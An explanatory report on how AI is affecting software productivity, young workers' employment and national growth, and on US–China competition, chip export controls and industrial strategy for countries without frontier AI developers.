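Conditions at the software company were unusually favourable for AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that colleagues review before they go into the product. He and colleagues obtained records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

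The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest came as they used it more. A trial lasting a few weeks might capture only that first 12%.

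The 1.46 estimate is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods gave increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods may count some of AI's effect as part of the general trend. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the more productive ones may have used it more. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. In code begun before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance, compared with 44% in newer code.

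Reviewers became the bottleneck because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to check. AI took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but problems such as code that nobody understands may take years to appear.

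#### Following the gains from code to customers

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same period would have made a poor comparison because too many people were using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

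| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits thus became a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. A growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

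The fall from one row to the next is what a bottleneck would produce. Demirer and colleagues measure its severity with an *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. They estimate 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which is low. In a simplified version with a single stage, where both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, output *Y* depends on AI's work *A* and human effort *H* like this:

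Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* doubles and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 21%. If *A* rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited AI work would add hardly anything more. If *A* and human effort both double, output doubles. This formula limits gains more than the bottleneck formula for a permit does, because here people don't move the time they save to the next stage.

Releases are a crude measure of output, since a company that publishes one update a month may triple the improvements in each update without releasing more often. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where some of the gains may be. The 0.25 figure describes how people worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI within months, and a firm that does this successfully eases the bottleneck.

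Other programming evidence also suggests that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised the quantity of code that people contributed by 3.6%.

Randomised trials would be more convincing than any of these comparisons, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. When it began a larger trial that August, so many developers refused to work without AI that METR called the results unreliable. The developers who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so such a trial would tend to underestimate the benefit.

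### Has AI cost young people jobs?

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They grouped occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

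The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of jobs by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. This doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs, because part of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

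The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily. It appears in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where AI mainly helps them do the tasks themselves. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, perhaps because AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude that AI caused all this. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap between them shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

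The most serious rival explanation is remote work. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The New York Federal Reserve found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Firms' reluctance makes sense if new staff learn by sitting near experienced ones, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that remote work makes junior workers more expensive to train. Jobs that people can do at home also often involve text and code, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate.

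Other findings point away from AI as the cause of recent graduates' difficulties in the job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The research group Employ America notes that recent graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years by September 2023, when only 3.7% of firms were using AI.

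These objections are strongest for the early part of the decline, because AI can't have caused what happened before firms used it. But that timing doesn't explain why the gap kept growing until June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for remote work, and remote work alone would not obviously produce a difference between jobs that AI automates and jobs that it assists. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has yet convincingly measured by how much. The European Central Bank is more cautious, saying in a passage quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026) that the evidence doesn't yet allow anyone to attribute the pattern specifically to generative AI or remote work.

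Fewer firms have reduced their workforce because of AI than expected to. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction, and 39% now expect one in the coming year.

### Has AI raised national productivity?

National statistics don't record AI's contribution separately, so economists usually estimate it by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the savings on that work. If AI cut the cost of tasks making up 5% of the economy by 30%, national productivity would rise by 1.5%. Spread over five years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

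Demirer and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu among those who question whether large gains on tasks produce equally large gains for a country. His best-known estimate, from 2024, was that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He relied on trials of early chatbots and similar tools, and the savings from coding agents could be much larger. But Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that multiplying the savings on each task by its share of the economy can exaggerate the benefit, because some of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. Neither adjustment is precise enough to give a reliable new estimate. Software developers have also adopted AI faster than most other workers, so their experience may not carry over to other jobs.

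### Could the effects simply be late?

People with short timelines can accept all these findings and reply that economic data lag behind the technology. This reply has considerable merit. The programming records that He and colleagues used end in April 2026 and the payroll records end in June, so neither covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Even at a company eager to use AI, developers needed about nine months to double their output. Computers took far longer to raise productivity because firms first had to reorganise around them, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow was still remarking on the missing gains.

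Employment data can also lag because job losses show up before job creation. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines why this happens, using American records that separate existing firms from new ones. ADP's main sample leaves out jobs at companies founded after January 2021, because it includes only firms that ADP has observed every month since then. This kind of lag would make AI look worse for workers than it is, so it doesn't support the short-timelines reply, which depends on a lag that makes AI look weaker than it is.

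The data also provide almost no information about what happens inside the frontier developers, because the Census Bureau counts each of them as one firm among millions. If AI took over nearly all the research at one of them, the national adoption rate and total employment would not change. So although the surveys are a reasonable test of whether AI is already transforming the economy, they can't show whether automated research is about to begin.

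These studies also cannot rule out a sudden change later. They all measure AI that people still have to direct and check, and output could jump once firms stop checking, as with the hospital's discharge letters. Ten more years of similar studies would not show when a system was reliable enough to use without checks until some firm had tried it.

This reply makes short timelines hard to test. If modest effects today are just as compatible with AI transforming the economy in 2029 as in 2060, they can't help anyone choose between the two. Suppose someone gives even odds to AGI being close and to AI being a normal technology, and thinks modest effects by now were 70% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second. After seeing modest effects, they should lower the chance that AGI is close from 50% to about 42%. Someone who thinks modest effects were equally likely either way should not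 change their mind, and cannot later claim the data as support unless they said in advance what would count.

The claim of a lag can be tested if its defenders say how long the lag should last. If systems like GPT-6 Astra can do a week of skilled work unaided, then by June 2027, nine months after its release, the most enthusiastic software firms should be releasing much more software that customers use, as well as writing more code. Ordinary firms would take longer, perhaps until 2028 or 2029. If the gap between commits and releases is still as wide by then, a lag will be a much weaker explanation for it. If the gap narrows quickly, and experienced workers in exposed jobs start to fall behind as young ones have, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that change will take decades will look too slow.

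## Do great powers gain more from the frontier or from wide adoption?

In October 2026, three-quarters of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the contest between the United States and China will depend more on how widely AI spreads through firms like these than on who invents better models. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he predicts that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades will decide the winner. People who expect AGI soon tend to think the opposite, because the country with the best models when it arrives might gain a lead that its rival could not close through wider adoption.

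### How does one country overtake another?

The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a *leading sector*, a new industry that is growing unusually fast. Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised this idea, according to the IMF's review of Ding's work (2024). The standard example is Britain, which pulled ahead in the first industrial revolution after inventions transformed its textile and iron industries. If the theory applies to AI, the country with the best AI companies would have the advantage.

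Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) starts from the idea that a few inventions, such as electricity, are *general-purpose technologies*, which keep improving and which almost every industry can use. Other countries soon learn about such an invention, so making it first brings only a brief advantage. Countries differ much more in how many ordinary engineers can adapt it to mines, railways or offices. Over several decades, the country with more of these engineers becomes more productive in most industries, and so outgrows a rival that excels in one or two. Ding's article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* therefore emphasises institutions that spread engineering skills more widely.

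Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century is the clearest test of the two theories. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated several leading sectors, including consumer electronics, so under the older theory Japan should have become the leading economy. But computers spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's, American productivity boomed in the 1990s, and Japan never took the lead.

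Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) disagree about Japan's case in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of scholars' reviews. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find it strong support for Ding, because the rival theory predicted a change of leader that did not happen. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, but that China is. Population gives some reason to agree with him. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so however well it used computers, it would have needed twice the output per person to match American output, while China, with about four times as many people, needs only about a quarter.

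Daniel Drezner finds Ding's book persuasive about the past but doubts that it helps with the present. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If green energy ends up spreading more widely than AI, a country that built its institutions around AI may have built the wrong ones. He also points out that, if Ding is right, a change in which country leads begins decades before anyone can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

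### What would make AI an exception?

Ding's theory depends on skilled people being scarce and slow to train. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by replacing workers and so driving its own diffusion. A capable enough model could do the work of the missing engineers. The country with the best models and the most chips to run them would then also have the largest skill base, so leading at the frontier and adopting widely would be almost the same achievement.

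Even then, a rival with slightly older models would get the same help a few months later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep its best systems to itself or improve them so quickly that a few months made an enormous difference. A single capability, most plausibly hacking, might also matter more than the rest of the economy.

Ding doubts both the rapid improvement and the decisive hacking capability. He said on a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Inside China's AI Strategy*, that he saw little evidence that a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. His example for hacking is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The most important systems are often *air-gapped* (physically separate from outside networks), so the attackers needed a person to carry the program in. They also built a replica of the site. Ding cites research by Rebecca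 Slayton that found that writing the software was a very small part of the total cost, and that is the part AI would reduce most.

Ding is convincing about nuclear sites and military command systems. But many hospitals, ports and power companies connect their computers to the internet, and an attacker with better AI would not need an agent inside them. Ding replies, much as Kapoor and Narayanan do, that AI helps defenders too.

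### Is Washington chasing the wrong prize?

Several critics of American strategy have made arguments close to Ding's. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), two analysts urge the United States to treat the AI contest as a marathon. They give the example of the petrol engine, whose modern version was built by a German, Nicolaus Otto, in 1876. The most prominent early leader in cars, however, was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production. The analysts want Washington to train civil servants to use AI, modernise government computing and buy AI on a large scale, partly so that private firms can see it working in a big bureaucracy. They do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI.

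Their description of the technology is now out of date. They wrote that the best models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning, and that GPT-5 looked like an ordinary advance. A year later, OpenAI's models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. The Ford example still holds because it concerns what happens after an invention works.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), written for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin argues that the race has no finish line. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he defined AGI as AI about as smart as an average person. He thinks rivals would soon copy it, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) similarly argues that the race is not worth running.

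Graylin's strongest evidence comes from the military. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude. A lead of a few months is worth little to a military that waits a year to use it. But a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would presumably hurry, and it could shorten the approval process more easily than it could create a lead from nothing.

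He also compares the contest to a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, while China collects hares by putting AI into factories and schools. The comparison works only if neither country could build superintelligence and profit from it alone, which advocates of racing deny.

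The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from April 2026, reaches similar conclusions and also calls for retraining and support for displaced workers. It shares so many figures and phrases with Graylin's article that an analyst should count the two as one piece of evidence.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, takes a more moderate view in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), also in Foreign Affairs. He sees separate contests over the best models, computing power, the technology other countries use, and AI in machines such as robots and weapons. The United States leads in the first two, but China could gain ground in the others. He expects neither country to win outright.

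#### Which country is better at adoption?

Ding and Graylin agree that adoption matters most but disagree about who is ahead. Ding wrote in his book that the United States was better placed to develop the skills AI needs, and he has said that China has a *diffusion deficit* because it ranked much higher on measures of its ability to invent than on measures of its ability to spread inventions. The first group of measures includes research spending at a country's top three companies and the rank of its top three universities. The second includes the use of cloud computing and the links between universities and firms. Ding says the Soviet Union's scientific successes misled Western analysts in the same way, although he thinks China is much better at diffusion than the Soviet Union was.

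Graylin cites 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots. He also notes that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that an Australian institute tracks, but that figure is based on published research, so it measures invention, as some of Ding's measures do. Downloads show developers' interest, but one developer can download a model many times and never use it in a product. The robots are better evidence of adoption, at least in manufacturing. Ding's measures are more relevant to ordinary offices and small firms, but they describe older technologies. Neither man has data for China comparable to the US Census Bureau's regular question about AI, so their dispute about adoption remains open.

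### What does leading at the frontier bring?

Computing power is the largest American advantage. Kahl estimates that American companies have about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. Because China has four times as many people, it has nearly 30 times less computing power per person, although American companies also serve many customers abroad.

This advantage helps with adoption as well as research. A hospital needs chips every time it uses AI to write a discharge letter, so a country short of chips has to ration its use or make do with smaller models. Chinese developers have become good at making do with smaller models. Ding attributes their interest in small, efficient, freely downloadable models partly to the chip shortage, and Graylin says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones. Kahl thinks the difference in quality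 is already marginal for drafting, translation and customer service.

The leader may also get dangerous capabilities first. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its skill at finding ways into computer systems, and the company restricted access to it. While rivals have nothing similar, the leader's government can repair its own networks and its spies can exploit other people's. Graylin considers such advantages highly temporary. He cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and tests suggesting that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was just as good at cyber tasks. But GPT-5.5 is also American, so its release shows how quickly one company can lose its lead, not that China is catching up. Public access does let attackers in any country try to misuse the model.

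*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a third argument. Automating the whole economy might produce more growth, but automating research in AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons would add more to national power, so competition would push governments towards those fields. The argument is plausible for software, but less so for weapons that factories have to build.

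### Is China racing to AGI?

China's cabinet, the State Council, published "AI Plus", the country's main policy for spreading AI, in August 2025. Abundanist's newsletter essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage* gives its targets as 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan applies these percentages to smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. People buying new phones could help meet such a target, so it is a weak measure of how many firms have changed the way they work. Still, the plan shows that officials want industries to use AI widely by 2027 and want AI to be part of the country's basic infrastructure by 2030.

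It is harder to tell whether they also expect AGI soon. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system that only recognises faces. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate on the question in early 2025 and judged that the sceptic had the better case. A few months after the Politburo meeting, the party newspaper explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, and said it was at an early stage. An industry ministry funding round that listed AGI as a priority also listed the metaverse. The data centres it described had 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

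There was also some evidence that China was pursuing the frontier. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. The Bank of China had just announced a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. But the money was also for robots, new materials and biological manufacturing, and ChinaTalk found no central project to build AGI.

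Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's ultimate goal and promised about $52 billion over three years for computing infrastructure. Others disagreed, including Baidu's Robin Li, who thought the best AI was still far from AGI. Funding was also limited. Alibaba's plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

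AGI has since moved up Beijing's list of priorities, but in August 2026 CNAS found that it was still not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also finds evidence that Americans misunderstand China's aims.

China is best understood as a country where several companies are trying to build AGI while the government mostly wants useful applications. That could change quickly. Graylin stresses how fiercely Chinese companies compete with one another, but accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks national interests are at stake. He notes that it has already pushed some to adapt their models to Chinese chips. In early 2025 those chips were scattered among many small data centres. If the government began to gather them into a few very large ones for a chosen developer, that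 would give the ministry better evidence of a shift towards AGI than another speech would.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A gap in months usually means how long it takes one group of models to match what another group could already do. Three recent estimates differ, but they measure different things:

| Source | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin and The Cipher Brief, 2026 | 2–3 months | American and Chinese frontier models, on no stated test |
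| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight models in general |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Cyber tasks |

*Open-weight* models are those that anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese, so Epoch's figure is a rough guide to Chinese models. But some open-weight models come from elsewhere, and some Chinese models, including Doubao, are closed. The figure from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, covers a narrower field in which a lead could matter a great deal.

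Graylin says the gap was once 12 to 14 months. His lower figure may be right for routine work, where many models now score nearly as well as the best. But a difference of a few percentage points on tests of routine work can hide a large difference on harder problems. Estimates of the gap also shrink when a Chinese company releases a model and grow when an American one does. Some people who give these estimates have products to sell. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, called the country "nanoseconds behind", according to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025).

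Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead, because developers use their newest systems privately before selling them. These comparisons may also overstate China's ability to lead, because a company can train its model on the answers of a better one (*distillation*) and catch up more cheaply than it could advance alone. Graylin replies that nearly all developers do this and that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. That share of researchers is good evidence that Chinese companies can do original work, but it doesn't show how much of their recent progress came from distillation.

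For general models, about four months is a reasonable working figure, with a somewhat larger gap in cyber operations. How much this costs China depends on how fast AI becomes more useful. Suppose a country's benefit equals the usefulness of its models multiplied by how widely it uses them. If usefulness doubles every *D* months, a country *G* months behind must use AI 2^(G/D) times as widely to get the same benefit:

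| Usefulness doubles every | 2-month gap | 4-month gap | 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 1 year | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 4 months | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.36 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 | 128 |

Nobody has measured usefulness in this sense. METR's time horizons double about every four months, but most of the extra code that developers write with AI has not led to extra releases, so the economic benefit is probably growing far more slowly. In the second row, a country four months behind can offset the lag with 26% more adoption, which is quite achievable. In the bottom row, it would need 16 times as much adoption. Ding's theory fits the conditions at the top of the table, but an intelligence explosion would create those at the bottom.

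Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models are a test of whether automated research is giving the United States a growing lead. If American developers kept improving their models twice as fast as Chinese developers, a four-month gap would grow to about ten months after a year. If the gap is still four months in late 2027, Chinese developers are either speeding up too or copying fast enough to keep pace.

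### Are chip export controls worth their cost?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Programmable Mutter describes the strategy as a bet on reaching self-improving AGI first. If the bet succeeds, it hardly matters that China has meanwhile learned to do without American suppliers.

Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the date. Suppose the controls leave China with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have, but the shortage spurs its chipmakers on, so that its computing power grows by 45% a year instead of 30%:

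| China's computing power | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 40 |
| In 3 years | 220 | 122 |
| In 15 years | 5,100 | 10,500 |

If AGI arrives in three years, China has little more than half the computing power it would have had without the controls. It breaks even after about eight years, and if AGI arrives in fifteen, it has twice as much as it would have had. Even an extra eight percentage points of growth a year would be enough to cancel the effect of the controls by year fifteen. With no extra growth, China would stay at 40% of the computing power it would have had without the controls, and they would look worthwhile on either date to someone who wanted China to have fewer chips.

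The long-term case against controls depends largely on whether they speed up China's chip industry. Graylin is sure they do, but China set up its first big national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began, so it would have tried to replace American chips anyway. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, but that is a smaller effect than creating the industry.

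The evidence on what the controls have achieved is mixed. Liang of DeepSeek has named access to advanced chips as one of his company's biggest bottlenecks, and Graylin accepts that Chinese chip technology is still one to two generations behind. Yet Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2022. Critics treat this as proof that the controls failed, but the gap might have closed faster without them. ChinaTalk's sceptic offered another explanation for China's lack of giant clusters, which is that no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to put that many chips in one place. By some estimates, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters. If the sceptic is right, the controls have been limiting China's ability to build giant clusters when it was not yet fully trying to build them.

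Relaxing export controls has not had the expected result either. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. Supporters hoped the sales would earn money and keep China using American technology. Beijing then required companies to get its permission before buying, and Graylin reports remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold by spring 2026. It is hard to keep China dependent on American chips if its government turns them down. Beijing also seems willing to slow its own developers for the sake of self-sufficiency, which is a strange choice if it expects AGI within three years.

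Someone who thinks only wide adoption matters could still favour export controls, because factories and hospitals also need chips to run AI. But chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so blocking a sale in 2026 does almost nothing directly to China's computing power in 2041. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are more likely to matter that far ahead, because they slow China in gaining the experience that each new generation of chips requires. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years would therefore have reason to focus more on equipment than on chips, while one that expected it in three would want to restrict both now.

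## Is industrial policy worthwhile for countries without frontier developers?

American export controls can hit allies as well as rivals. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched days earlier. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way round the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), sorting users by nationality was too difficult. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

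People who expect AGI soon can treat those 19 days as a preview. They argue that if companies abroad reach AGI in about three years, a chip plant or research institute that a government announces now will open too late to matter. On this view, money for a domestic chatbot company or a modest supercomputer is also misspent, because the country will mainly need access to the best foreign models, which neither provides. A government could carry out its national AI strategy perfectly and still need Washington's permission to use the most valuable technology in the world.

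In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and conclude that Europe is not ready for it. In late 2025, Europe's best models were six to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. The EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% for the United States, and its industrial electricity cost more than two and a half times as much as America's in 2023. The computing figures are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines.

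### How many useful years would a project get?

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later, in late 2024. On the same schedule, a government that announced a similar plant at the end of 2026 could expect its first chips in mid-2031. It might well wait longer, since TSMC had decades of experience and large American subsidies.

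A public computing facility can open sooner. The British government announced in September 2023 that Bristol would host the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in July 2025. Commercial data centres in Europe often take much longer, because approval alone averages about 48 months, according to Negele and colleagues. The time needed to train people depends on the course. The table assumes that a ministry needs a year to set up a two-year degree and six months to set up a six-month course for working engineers.

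| Project announced at the end of 2026 | Years to first results | Useful years before AGI in 3 years | Useful years before AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant, at TSMC Arizona's pace | 4.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Supercomputer, at Isambard-AI's pace | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Data centre with average EU approval and 18 months' building | 5.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Two-year degree | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Six-month course | 1 | 2 | 9 |

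RAND Europe's window for the arrival of AGI runs from roughly three years away to more than thirteen, so a minister who accepts it still doesn't know whether a chip plant would get five useful years before AGI or none.

The table also leaves out a project's value after AGI arrives. Suppose the chip plant runs for 20 years. If its chips keep their full value after AGI, the arrival date makes no difference. If they keep half, the plant produces the equivalent of 10 years of full-value output when AGI is three years away, and about 13 when it is ten years away. Early AGI would ruin the investment only if it made chips nearly worthless, but it would more likely raise demand for them.

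The value of training depends much more on when AGI arrives. Suppose the six-month course teaches skills that would normally last ten years, but AGI removes 90% of their value. The course is then worth 9.1 years of useful skills if AGI is ten years away, but only 2.8 if AGI is three years away. The slow project can therefore be safer than the course. A ministry deciding what to cut should ask both when each project would open and what it would still be good for once AI can do most cognitive work.

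### What could these countries do instead?

Leicht's preferred strategy is to own a *bottleneck*, something that stays scarce when intelligence becomes cheap. AI might design a better drug or robot, but someone still has to make it. His examples are the Dutch and Taiwanese positions in the chip supply chain, South Korean and Japanese robotics, and German manufacturing. He wants governments to prepare such industries for AI by digitising factories, removing obstacles to the use of their data and securing the energy to expand. Governments could then offer the United States something valuable in return for AI models and protection.

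He argues that AI multiplies the industrial capacity a country already has. Suppose China has 150 units of capacity and the United States has 100, and Chinese AI doubles what each unit produces. American AI would have to triple output per unit to keep up. If Germany and Japan contributed another 50 units, doubling would be enough. Allies with factories would therefore be valuable to Washington, unless AGI let America build its own factories quickly.

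Foreign buyers may also acquire bottleneck firms before the owners know what they are worth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht urged governments to screen foreign purchases of industrial firms, and mentioned Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus as a possible buyer. He tells governments to think "in months, not decades". That is realistic for screening purchases or changing data rules, but hardly for building a robotics industry. The strategy therefore suits countries that already have the industry, and they will still have better factories if AI disappoints.

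A country that controls a bottleneck may still be unable to use it to apply pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But Negele and colleagues point out that ASML relies on American technology, including its own laser division in the United States, so Washington can restrict its business too. Europe also needs American security guarantees, cloud services and energy, which makes it harder to pressure the United States. Cutting off China would invite economic retaliation and might speed up Chinese efforts to replace ASML.

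#### Trading data centres for access

Leicht's more immediate proposal is that a country host data centres that frontier developers need, in return for a written promise of access to the same models that American customers get. He thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. By his estimates for a larger project, that much capacity would cost around $50 billion, but the technology companies would ideally pay. The government would mainly contribute land, power and fast permits, but in Europe an average approval takes four years, twice the upper end of his schedule.

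He would rather deal with companies than with the US government, because it can reopen an agreement over an unrelated issue. He told 80,000 Hours that the US government brought food safety standards into talks on a British-American technology deal in December 2025, and that OpenAI later pulled back from its part of the deal, citing copyright and energy prices. A company with valuable data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby for the host countries. As of June 2026, he knew of no agreement that included guaranteed access, so the idea is untested. He acknowledges that it would not have helped with Fable, since American customers lost access to the model too.

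#### Building an allied frontier model

The only complete protection against losing access is to own a frontier model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that this would cost a coalition of democracies about $500 billion over four years. He calls the figures educated guesses. They add up as follows:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
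| Renting computing power until these open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Compensation to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The coalition would probably begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk too much in their relations with the United States. The project is meant to end American control but would need American chips, so Leicht suggests threatening to withhold ASML's machines if the United States refused to sell the chips. With luck, the coalition could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch.

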